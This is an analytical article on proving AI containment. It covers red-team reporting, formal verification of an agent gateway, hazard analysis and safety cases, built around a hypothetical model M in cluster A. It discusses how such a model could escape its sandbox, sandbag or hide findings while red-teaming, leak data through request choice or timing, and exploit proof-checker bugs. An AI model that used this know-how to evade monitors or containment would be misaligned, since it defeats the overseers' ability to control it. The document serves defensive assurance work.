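Nuclear regulators have long had to test defences against attackers who plan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has carried out force-on-force inspections at commercial power plants since 1991. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, specialists first work through attack scenarios on a mock-up of the plant and use what they learn to plan several commando-style assaults on its weakest points. A mock force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, using electronic equipment instead of live weapons. A second set of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

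Security tests at US nuclear plants use a standardised attacker. Before September 2001, plant operators assembled mock forces from their own guards, guards from other plants and state police, which made the tests inconsistent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes the dedicated force that replaced them, which is trained to the regulator's standards in tactics, weapons and fitness. AI developers have no such common attacker, so a clean result from one company's red team is hard to compare with another's.

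*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 mock attackers had beaten the defences at 27 of 57 nuclear plants, even though the owners had strengthened security for the tests. Later results were better. The Congressional Research Service (2012) counted 136 inspections up to 2010, typically with three mock attacks each. Ten of those attacks, or roughly 2.5%, destroyed a complete set of target equipment.

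The planners choose scenarios likely to expose weaknesses, which pushes the 2.5% figure up, but the guards know roughly when to expect an attack, which pushes it down. The figure therefore does not measure the chance that real terrorists would succeed. Each plant also runs very few exercises, and three successful defences show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below 63%. The exercise is useful because a capable attacker with inside information targets the most likely weak points, and its stated purpose is to find deficiencies that need correcting.

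Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April to phase out regulator-led drills by 2028. Plant operators will then run the drills while the regulator observes. Gardner's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* (2026) reports the regulator's argument that conflicts of interest matter less as the programme moves from pass-or-fail testing to training. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the regulator is dangerously undermining plant security. Training may well improve the guards, but an exercise that nobody can fail is weak evidence that a defence works. Red-teaming that produces only a list of bugs is weak evidence too.

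Safes offer a different model because they are rated by how long they resist attack. In the United States, a safe rated TL-30 has withstood testers with a specified set of tools for 30 minutes, counting only the time they spend attacking it. The safe might still be opened given more time, so the buyer can compare the 30 minutes with the time a guard needs to respond to the alarm.

A timed rating would suit cluster A's shutdown rule, which assumes that M needs at least 20 minutes to get from the sandbox through the perimeter. The developer can test that assumption by starting many attackers outside the sandbox and timing how long they take to get through the perimeter. It should use the fastest time, not the average, and state how many copies worked together, since a thousand copies can do a thousand hours of work in one hour.

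The comparison with safes fails once containment is breached. Drilling through one steel door does little to speed up drilling through the next, but a software flaw that took a red team 300 hours to find may take seconds to use again. A containment rating therefore has to lapse on the first breach.

### Models as permanent attackers

OpenAI has its strongest models attack its research systems, and it said in August that it was also investing in automation so that its models could continuously test the boundaries against simulated attacks. Automation removes much of the labour cost from the trial formula. It also provides a realistic attacker, because the closest match to M is another copy of M.

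A breach found this way is strong evidence if an independent recorder confirms it. Continuous attacks also catch new configuration mistakes quickly, while human red teams visit too rarely to do this.

A long clean record is much weaker evidence than its length suggests, because copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots. If the correlation between attempts, ρ, is 0.1, the correction for similar attempts reduces a thousand attacks by one model to about ten independent ones. A million attacks also count as about ten, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. The value 0.1 is invented, but any positive correlation creates a ceiling. To get past it, the developer needs different kinds of attackers, such as models from other companies, older models with other tools, and people.

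The attacking model could also deliberately underperform or conceal what it finds. The developer can check for this by planting flaws, provided the model can't distinguish them from real ones. Even if no attack succeeds, the result only covers attackers up to the skill of the models used.

### What a red-team report should state

Readers can only weigh a red-team result if they know how the testers obtained it. Current practice is poor. Kaur looked through nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. A report on containment needs at least the following:

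- **The attacker.** Who or what attacked, with what skills and tools? For a model, this includes its version and its measured hacking ability.
- **Access.** What did the attackers know about the defences, and where did they start? Failure by a team that had the source code means more than failure by a team that had to guess.
- **Effort.** How many separate campaigns were there, and how much working time and computing power went into each?
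- **Stopping rule.** When did the testers plan to stop, and did they keep to the plan?
- **All results.** This covers partial successes, abandoned campaigns and breaches that the developer has since repaired.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes a similar set of questions for AI red-teaming in general, including which threat the exercise covers, who is on the team and whether anyone could reproduce it. Effort matters especially because outside testers often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If testers find no problems in four days, they may simply have run out of time.

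Some of these details are too sensitive to publish, but that needn't prevent complete reporting. US law requires the NRC to send Congress a yearly report, in classified and unclassified versions, on every force-on-force evaluation and any corrective action. A developer could write two versions of its report in the same way.

For cluster A, the public version might read as follows, again with invented figures:

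> **Attacker:** four human specialists directing groups of up to 1,000 copies of M. M had scored 8 hours on the break-in exercises a week earlier.<br>
> **Access:** the tools M has in training, plus the sandbox's source code. All campaigns started inside the sandbox.<br>
> **Effort:** 60 campaigns of 48 hours, each with no memory of the others.<br>
> **Stopping rule:** 60 campaigns, fixed in advance.<br>
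> **Control:** in separate trials, the attackers found a planted flaw in 17 of 20 copies of the cluster.<br>
> **Results:** no breach. M left the sandbox in three campaigns, and the perimeter stopped it each time. No campaign was abandoned.<br>
> **Supports:** if the campaigns were independent, a failure probability below about 5% per campaign against this attacker, at 95% confidence.

The target is 0.05%, a hundred times lower. A hundred copies of the cluster would need about four months to run 5,990 such campaigns, and by then the developer might well have a stronger M. Most of the remaining evidence has to come from the design.

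## Analysing and proving the design

Testing shows how containment performed against the attacks that someone tried. Evidence from the design can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of. If a computer's only connection is a cable to one other machine, an engineer can conclude without thousands of trials that the cable can't carry data directly to a third. The engineer still has to check that there is no second cable or wireless card, but inspecting the computer is enough to confirm this.

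Engineers get such evidence mainly in two ways. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a piece of software follows a rule for every possible input, and a program checks each step of the proof. In hazard analysis, they search systematically for ways the whole system, including its staff, could cause harm.

### Treating the model as able to output anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies formal verification to the software layer that carries out an AI model's requests, such as reading a file or calling a tool. It doesn't try to prove anything about the model itself. The layer accepts only a fixed set of actions, and the proof treats the model as an empty procedure that may return any of these actions, with any arguments, at every step. Because the proof covers every action the model could choose, the result holds whether the model is brilliant,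 malicious or random. It also still holds if further training makes the model better at choosing actions.

The policy that the layer must enforce is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′). Here *s* is the layer's state before a step, *a* is the action the model requests, *e* is the resulting event at the boundary, and *s*′ is the state afterwards. If the layer refuses a request, *e* is an event with no outside effect. The theorem is that Π holds at every step, for every sequence of actions. Moon and Varshney describe the layer twice, once as a short abstract model and once in operational detail. The proof has four parts:

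1. The abstract version satisfies its own policy whatever actions it receives.
2. The two versions start in matching states.
3. For every step the detailed version can take, the abstract version can take one with the same action and a matching event, and the two end in matching states.
4. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the matching detailed step satisfies Π.

Every run of the detailed version then has a counterpart in the abstract version. The abstract version never violates its policy, so the detailed version never violates Π.

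The method only works for rules about actions, their arguments, the resulting events and the layer's state, such as "No data goes to an unlisted address." It doesn't work for a rule like "The model never misleads its user", because someone would have to interpret the model's words.

Moon and Varshney tried this on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. They proved that an agent reads files only under one folder, calls only tools on a list, and stays within a step limit. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and compiled the verified code into Python. When they gave the running program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones. To their knowledge, nobody had proved such properties of an agent framework before.

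AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. In four runs on two small agents, Dafny accepted every final proof and took at most 2.5 seconds per path through the program. This is encouraging because the labour of writing proofs by hand has long kept formal verification rare. But PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks to future work.

### A gateway with four requests

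Moon and Varshney point out that if the layer offers the model a general command line, the guarantee is only as good as the command line. M writes and runs code, so a proof about the software that passes M's commands to the sandbox would achieve little. A proof about the gateway through which traffic leaves the sandbox would be more useful. Suppose that cluster A's gateway recognises four requests and permits three of them.

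| Request from M | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| page(*n*) | Sends the number *n* to the page store, if *n* is in the store's index |
| package(*name*) | Sends the name to the package copy, if the name is on a list |
| answer(*text*) | Saves the text in a results file inside the cluster |
| connect(*address*) | Nothing |

The gateway ignores unlisted numbers and names, and it sends at most 1,000 messages per run. Under the policy, every message leaving the cluster must be either a listed number sent to the page store or a listed name sent to the package copy, and a run must not send more than 1,000 messages.

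The proof is by induction. At the start of a run no message has left, so the policy holds. Now suppose it holds after some number of steps. M's next request must be one of the four:

- A page or package request sends a message only if the item is listed and fewer than 1,000 messages have left, so afterwards the total is at most 1,000.
- An answer stays inside the cluster.
- A connect request has no effect.

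The policy therefore holds after the next step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. For a run of 1,000 requests, a tester would have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders to check, even before choosing page numbers.

A programmer might later change the gateway to pass on page numbers missing from the index, so that the store can fetch those pages from the internet. The proof for page requests would then fail, and the checker would report the failure. A tester would notice the change only by requesting a page missing from the index.

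The proof also bounds how much information M can smuggle out through its choice of requests. With a billion pages and packages to choose from, each request carries at most about 30 bits, so a thousand requests carry just under four kilobytes, roughly a page of text. At a thousand requests per run, the 200,000 runs in the developer's claim could carry about 750 megabytes in total. That is less than a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, but enough for many passwords. These figures exclude information M could signal through the timing of its requests.

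### What the proof leaves out

The policy may be wrong. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, which describes the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". For instance, Moon and Varshney's rule for reading files requires a file's path to start with the name of the permitted folder. A shortcut inside that folder can lead to a file elsewhere, and the shortcut's path would still satisfy the rule unless other software resolved the shortcut first.

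A rule can also be true only because there is nothing for it to apply to, as in Moon and Varshney's experiment. One of their agents kept a record of the documents it had read, but the standard specification template had no field for this. When the AI model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the template's record of tool calls permanently empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the list was then true because there were no recorded calls. The specification had passed three automatic checks, two of which deliberately damage the proof to confirm that Dafny rejects it. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

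M could also do harm even if every message through the gateway complied with the policy. For example, it could put malicious code in an answer, and an engineer might later run that code outside the cluster.

Moon and Varshney's method doesn't cover the operating system and hardware beneath the gateway. They mention a Linux flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. Engineers can extend proofs to lower layers, as they have for seL4, whose proofs reach the C code and, on some processors, the binary code. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the developers had to review by hand. The proofs also require that devices with direct access to memory are either absent or well behaved, and AI clusters contain many such devices, including graphics processors and fast network cards.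 seL4's proof of confidentiality also doesn't cover signals sent through timing.

The proof checker can be faulty too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the widely used checker Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear correct. A mathematician is unlikely to find such a bug by accident, but a model that writes proofs about its own containment might have a reason to look for one.

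Bugs found in verified software suggest that an assessor should look first at the parts a proof assumes are correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three research prototypes that run across several computers for more than eight months. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved part to the network and disks, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. One of the 16 allowed a user to inject commands.

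A later test on a verified compression program had similar results. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran 105 million automated tests and found no memory errors in the program's verified code. It found one in the software that runs every Lean program, and a way to crash an unverified file-reading component. In both cases the proofs were effective where they applied, so an assessor should concentrate on the assumptions around them.

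| Assumption | How an assessor could check it for cluster A |
|---|---|
| The policy forbids what the developer wants to forbid | List unacceptable outcomes before reading the policy, then see whether the policy excludes each one. Check that the proof fails for a deliberately unsafe gateway |
| All traffic from M passes through the gateway | Trace every connection from the sandbox machines. Switch the gateway off, run hostile test code in the sandbox and record anything that gets out |
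| The running gateway matches the proved one | Rebuild it from the proved source and compare the two. Send malformed requests to the unproved code that reads M's messages |
| Hardware and lower software behave as expected | Review the low-level code, list the devices with direct memory access, and measure how much M can signal through timing |
| The proof checker is correct | Repeat the check with a second checker that different people wrote |
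| Permitted requests are harmless | Have a red team use only permitted requests, and find out who or what uses M's answers |

Testing the connecting code is usually manageable, because it typically has only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test this code, the specifications and the verification tools, and detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

A proof also no longer applies once the software changes. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that each add-on for an AI agent carry a proof, which a machine re-checks every time an agent loads the add-on. People would judge whether the add-on should exist. Cluster A could similarly block any gateway from starting if its proof fails the check.

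### Searching the whole system for failures

Even a perfect gateway is only one part of cluster A. A fault tree helps to find out which faults in the rest of the system could lead to a breach. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. For cluster A, the event is that traffic from M reaches an unlisted address. For that, M has to leave the sandbox *and* the perimeter has to let its traffic through. Each of these has several possible causes:

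- M leaves the sandbox because of a flaw in the virtual machine, a configuration mistake, *or* a stolen administrator password.
- The perimeter lets the traffic through because of an overly broad firewall rule, a flaw in the gateway, *or* the same stolen password.

The analyst then lists the smallest combinations of causes that lead to the breach. Four are pairs, such as a configuration mistake and a broad firewall rule. The fifth is the stolen password alone, so this design breaks the rule that no single fault may lead to a breach. Given a probability for each cause, the analyst could also calculate the probability of the breach, provided the calculation accounts for faults that share a common cause.

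Fault trees are less useful for accidents in which every part worked as its designers intended. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, says fault trees overlook important causes such as flawed requirements. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about accidents are no longer complete. Leveson has a stake in this argument, having created an alternative, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control.

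STPA has four steps. Applied to the rule that M must stop within ten minutes of leaving its sandbox, they could go as follows:

1. Define the losses and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The loss is that M breaks into an outside machine, and the dangerous state is that M is still running ten minutes after its escape.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A monitor reports on M and normally stops it automatically. If that fails, a reviewer can order the stop.
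3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. Someone might not give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Here the reviewer's order to stop comes too late.
4. Find out how that could happen. The reviewer might see the alert but wait for a manager's approval, or the alert might be stuck in a queue. The order might go to the wrong job. Or the right job might end while other jobs that M started continue.

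A search for broken components would miss a reviewer who waits for approval, because the reviewer may be following the company's procedure exactly. Each explanation then becomes a requirement. For example, an order to stop M must also end every job that M has started.

### Three methods applied to coding agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose agents write its code. They based the company on public documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It already had sandboxes, monitoring, human code review and protection for its weights, and they asked what could still go wrong.

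They use "loss of control" to mean that staff can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. This is broader than a breach of containment. But containment depends on this control, because an agent that can change the company's code may be able to change its own sandbox.

One analysis used a method called STECA to examine the written plan for controlling AI agents, assembled from published policies and laws. The plan contained 21 control relationships, and the public documents name nobody responsible for four of them: keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The documents name an officer who may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who may withdraw that permission. Companies may have filled these gaps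 internally, so the finding covers only what outsiders can verify.

The researchers used STPA to identify eight dangerous states, including one where the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities and another where the agents work faster than people can detect and stop a problem. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, which the researchers checked and then reduced to about 30 types with the help of a second copy of the model. One type is a stop order that comes too late because of slow procedures or delayed alerts. OpenAI's delay in stopping a run in September, three months after the study, gives the method some support, but a list of 30 broad types will match most incidents.

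The third method, FRAM, looks for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a failure. It produced four patterns:

- Several controls loosen together. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alarms that never catch anything, and reviewers have more code to check.
- A new model arrives overnight while the monitors are still calibrated for the old one.
- Code and tests written by agents become the standard by which people judge later work by agents.
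- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

Loosening several controls at once directly affects the calculation for cluster A. Even if the sandbox and the perimeter have separate software, passwords and administrators, both could weaken because everyone is under pressure to finish the same project.

Carlucci and colleagues don't rank these problems or estimate how likely they are, because that would require internal data. FRAM normally relies on watching people work, but they had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. They expect other analysts would have produced somewhat different lists. They dropped a pattern in which data leaked as a side effect of normal work, because it was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. They recommend that developers regularly give auditors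 figures such as the number and age of sandbox exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, so that auditors can check whether controls are actually loosening.

### Which methods carry over to AI

Formal verification, fault trees and STPA apply to containment almost unchanged, because they deal with ordinary software, machines and organisations. A gateway is a conventional program, and Amazon already verifies some of its own security measures mathematically. The staff who have to stop M work with alarms and procedures, as operators do in a chemical plant. None of these methods requires knowing what M learned in training, because an analyst can assume that M does the worst thing it can.

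Carlucci and colleagues used STECA and STPA in their standard form, but had to drop FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently, because AI agents don't. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it can reveal gradual neglect but not an attack by M. The team decided against fault trees, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. That objection is weaker for cluster A, where the developer has defined in advance what counts as a breach.

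Engineers usually enter failure rates in a fault tree, but the data to do this for AI containment is lacking. Unlike a valve, an AI model could also help write its own safety analysis, since models already write code, specifications and proofs. The developer could let M write the proof for the gateway, because a sound checker will reject an invalid proof, but it should not let M write the policy, because the checker would accept a valid proof that the gateway enforces the wrong policy.

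## Assembling the safety case and stating the remaining doubt

The imaginary developer now has three kinds of evidence about cluster A: results of attacks, analyses and proofs of the design, and limits on how staff may run the cluster. None is enough on its own to show that the cluster meets the target. A safety case combines them using claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a record that someone can inspect, such as a test log. An argument is the reason the evidence makes the claim likely.

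Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" has evidence below it but no argument. For cluster A, 60 campaigns without a breach are evidence, but they support a claim about M only if the attackers were at least as capable as M. The argument is that the attackers were copies of M with extra information and human help. Once the developer has written that down, a critic can dispute it, for instance by asking whether the copies really tried.

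### A short case for cluster A

The main claim is that the probability of at least one breach in the first half of 2027 is below 0.5%. The developer expects ten serious attempts in that time, so the two barriers together must fail on no more than one attempt in 2,000.

Dividing this target evenly between independent barriers would have allowed each to fail about once in 45 attempts, but the red-team report rules that out. M left the sandbox in three of 60 campaigns, and at 97.5% confidence the true rate could be as high as 14%. The perimeter may then let M through at most once in 280 tries, since 0.14 × 1/280 = 0.0005. The perimeter stopped M all three times, but three trials are far too few to show that it meets this limit. The developer therefore needs the proof about the gateway and about 1,030 clean trials that start outside the sandbox.

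| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| M has no way out that avoids the barriers | A trace of every connection from the sandbox machines; a test with the gateway switched off | Design analysis, test result |
| M leaves the sandbox in at most 14% of serious attempts | Three escapes in 60 campaigns | Test result |
| Once outside the sandbox, M gets through the perimeter at most once in 280 tries | Proof that the gateway sends only listed requests; a review of the firewall rules; 1,030 clean trials | Design proof, test result |
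| No single fault opens both barriers | A fault tree; separate administrator accounts | Design analysis |
| M makes at most ten serious attempts in six months | Monitoring records from earlier runs; a cap on the number of runs | Test result, operating limit |
| M's skill stays within the limit in the claim | Regular break-in exercises; a rule that runs stop if M exceeds the limit | Test result, operating limit |
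| The cluster in use matches the one the developer tested | Daily configuration checks; a gateway that won't start without a valid proof | Operating limit |

Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.0005 per attempt, provided that M has no other way out and no single fault opens both barriers. With the limit on attempts, this comes to 0.5% over six months. The last two rows are necessary because all the other evidence describes one version of M and one version of the cluster. The rule that the cluster must stop M within ten minutes would need a separate branch, with timing tests as evidence.

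OpenAI has done some similar work on its real clusters. Help Net Security reports that after the July breakout, the company cut back standing privileges (access rights that are always on) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A developer could cite such changes as evidence that no single fault opens both barriers.

Operating limits differ from the other evidence because they are promises about the future. The record of a campaign in December remains accurate in May, but the cap on M's skill offers no protection if staff stop measuring that skill. A good safety case therefore specifies what happens automatically when someone fails to meet a limit.

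The row on ten attempts is probably the weakest, because it depends on M's tendencies. With 100 attempts, the probability of a breach would be about 5%.

### What doubt does to the number

Any of these seven sub-claims could be wrong, and so could the reasoning that connects them. The residual doubt is the probability that the argument for a claim is wrong, and the 0.5% doesn't include it.

Suppose an assessor is willing to make only one statement: with confidence 1 − *x*, the failure probability per attempt is at most *p*. The assessor doesn't estimate how bad the containment is if that statement is false. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, assume the worst in both cases. If the statement is true, the failure probability is exactly *p*. If it is false, the containment fails every time. The average of the two is

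(1 − *x*) × *p* + *x* × 1 = *p* + *x* − *px*.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work through an example that happens to match cluster A. A claimed failure probability of 0.0005, held with 95% confidence, supports a figure no lower than 0.050475. At 20 attempts a year, that is about one breach a year instead of one in 100 years. Almost all of the 0.050475 comes from the 5% doubt, so a claim ten times as strict, held with the same confidence, would still support only about 0.05.

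To support a target of 0.0005, both the claim and the doubt have to be smaller than 0.0005. With a claim of 0.0001, the doubt must be below about 0.04%, so only one in 2,500 arguments as good as this one could be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a stricter target, one failure in 100,000 demands, for which an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. They think it unlikely that real experts would claim this much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

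The assumption that failure is certain if the argument is wrong is pessimistic, but it is less far-fetched for containment than for a valve, since M may be able to reuse a way out. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder version for an assessor who is sure of being wrong by no more than a factor of 100. The bound for cluster A would then be about 0.003, which is still six times the target. The assessor would also have to justify the factor of 100, and nobody has the data on AI containment to do so.

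Doubt also matters in less extreme calculations. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve specialists to judge a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three thought its failure rate was very high. The other nine were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, but their combined judgement implied an average of about 0.01, right at the limit, because they allowed a small chance that it was much higher.

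The result also depends on what the target counts. Bishop and colleagues warn against treating a bound for one attempt as the known failure rate and using it to calculate the risk over many attempts. If the argument is wrong, that single mistake affects every attempt rather than adding a new risk each time. For cluster A over six months, 5% doubt means at worst a 5% chance that M gets out straight away, plus roughly the 0.5% risk that the developer already accepted. The total is about 5.5%, or eleven times the target.

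On this basis, a claim of 0.0001 per attempt would meet the six-month target with up to 0.4% doubt, ten times what the per-attempt target allows. The developer can use the 0.4% figure only if the first breach ends the runs. If M could escape repeatedly without anyone noticing, the number of breaches would matter too.

### Where a smaller doubt could come from

It helps to know which part of the case the doubt comes from. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and judging such cases, takes the doubt in a claim to be at most the sum of the doubts in its sub-claims. With seven sub-claims, a total doubt of 5% allows an average of about 0.7% each. A total of 0.04% would allow about 0.006% each, or one chance in 17,500 of being wrong about, say, the list of connections.

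*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that, under this rule, every extra sub-claim with any uncertainty lowers the calculated confidence. A developer who writes down an eighth assumption then looks worse than one who makes the same assumption without stating it. The method permits manual corrections, but those bring back the judgement that the arithmetic was meant to constrain. Ranking developers by the totals they report would therefore be a mistake. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use probability as only one of four ways to judge a case, alongside its logic, how it stands up to counter-arguments, and what risks remain.

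Tests can remove some kinds of doubt quickly. One clean attempt shows that containment doesn't fail every time. After 50 clean attempts, the worst system that could still easily have passed is one that fails about once in 50 attempts. The table shows Bishop and colleagues' results for an assessor who starts with 95% confidence in a claim of 0.0005. In the last column, the assessor also believes there is an even chance that the system has no flaws.

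| Clean attempts | Failure probability the case supports | The same, with an even chance of no flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0020 |
| 50 | 0.00088 | 0.00061 |
| 100 | 0.00069 | 0.00042 |
| 1,000 | 0.00052 | 0.00019 |

By the same formula, the 60 campaigns against cluster A would lower the bound to about 0.0008. On their own, they supported only a figure below 5%. The bound is much lower here because the design had already given the assessor good reasons to believe the claim.

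In the middle column the bound never falls below 0.0005, however long the tests go on, because the assessor has never said that the true figure might be lower. The last column shows how to get below that limit. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to believe that a very simple, formally verified system is perfect than that a complicated one fails extremely rarely. A gateway with four requests is a reasonable candidate for being judged perfect, but a whole cluster is not.

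The table assumes realistic attacks and perfect detection of breaches. Suppose that one of the assessor's five percentage points of doubt concerns those assumptions. M may have held back during the campaigns, or the real cluster may have a maintenance link that the test copies lack. A clean result is equally likely whether or not this doubt is justified, so it doesn't reduce the doubt. The bound therefore stays above 0.01, which is twenty times the target, even after a million clean attempts.

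A second, independent line of argument could help with this, because it can still support the claim if the first is mistaken. Engineers call these lines "legs". For cluster A, one leg could be the attacks and the other the proofs. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong and the mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. With a third such leg, all three would be wrong in about 0.01% of cases, which is small enough.

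But arguments can fail together for the same reason barriers can. If a tenth of each leg's doubt comes from a shared source, such as an incomplete list of connections, then three legs leave a doubt of about 0.5%, and adding more hardly lowers it. Both legs for cluster A rely on that list. A better second leg would use a different source, such as a team that traces the cables without seeing the developer's diagrams. British standards for defence and air traffic software have recommended a second leg, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues they gave no guidance on how much confidence it adds.

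If the evidence can't support the claim, the developer can also weaken the claim and rely more on other safeguards. Britain did this in the early 1990s when it licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its software protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would do, partly because there was a simpler hardware backup for which engineers could justify a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive tests later supported it. The equivalent for cluster A would be a hardware filter, simple enough to inspect completely, that can pass only page numbers of a fixed length.

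British operators already had to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. After Sizewell, a British study group that included two of the *Confidence* paper's authors suggested that operators should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that they had done so. Regulators had not adopted this principle by 2011. It would suit AI developers, who can often run another round of checks even if nobody can say what level of confidence is enough.

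### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls for developers to write structured safety documents, similar to safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The documents would have to give evidence on three safeguards. In the case for cluster A, alignment training should reduce the number of attempts, containment should make each attempt less likely to succeed, and monitoring should shorten whatever follows. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should attack the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure with versions of the model saved during training. The Indian Express adds that developers should store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. If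 nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

The rules about people are more unusual. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes them in the most detail:

- Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The team responsible for the training has to respond.
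- Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check that it is valid.
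- The developer has a plan to suspend every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

The guidelines also address the possibility that the system under examination produced some of the evidence, a problem most other industries don't have. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, including data it generated and work it graded, so that they can undo the effects. If M had graded the break-in exercises that measure its own skill, the developer would have to repeat those exercises.

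In September, OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice. On 18 November, it described safety cases as a process it had introduced. By then it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It also continued to ban live internet access during frontier training and to have its own models carry out test attacks. It had signed agreements with four outside assessors, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their work complements the company's safety cases.

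It is less clear how much of the procedure for dissent and vetoes was in force. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group, which would allow a case to go through without that review. OpenAI has also published no figure for the doubt it considers acceptable, so outsiders couldn't tell how sure the company was even from a complete set of documents.

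### Objections to AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who work on the safety of complex systems at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and change the design accordingly. AI researchers have mostly written about a document that a developer produces once a model is finished to show that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

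If AI developers leave out the methods, they lose the main reason for using safety cases, which is their record in other industries. The result may be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the organisation already believed. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, yet one of the aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006.

The criticism about timing is only partly fair to the AI literature. Buhl and colleagues include model design and training among the decisions developers should be able to justify but, according to Feakins and colleagues, discuss this only briefly. OpenAI's guidelines go further by requiring the documents before a run continues, but they cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. The safety case for Cluster A starts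 from M's existing hacking skill and assesses whether the barriers can cope with it. A case that began earlier would also have examined whether M needed to learn hacking at all.

Feakins and colleagues also note that safety and security have traditionally had separate kinds of case, and that moving from one to the other causes practical difficulties. This matters for containment, which is both a safety and a security problem. Unlike the weather an aircraft must withstand, M might be able to read the case for cluster A, which is a good reason to keep the case where M can't reach it.

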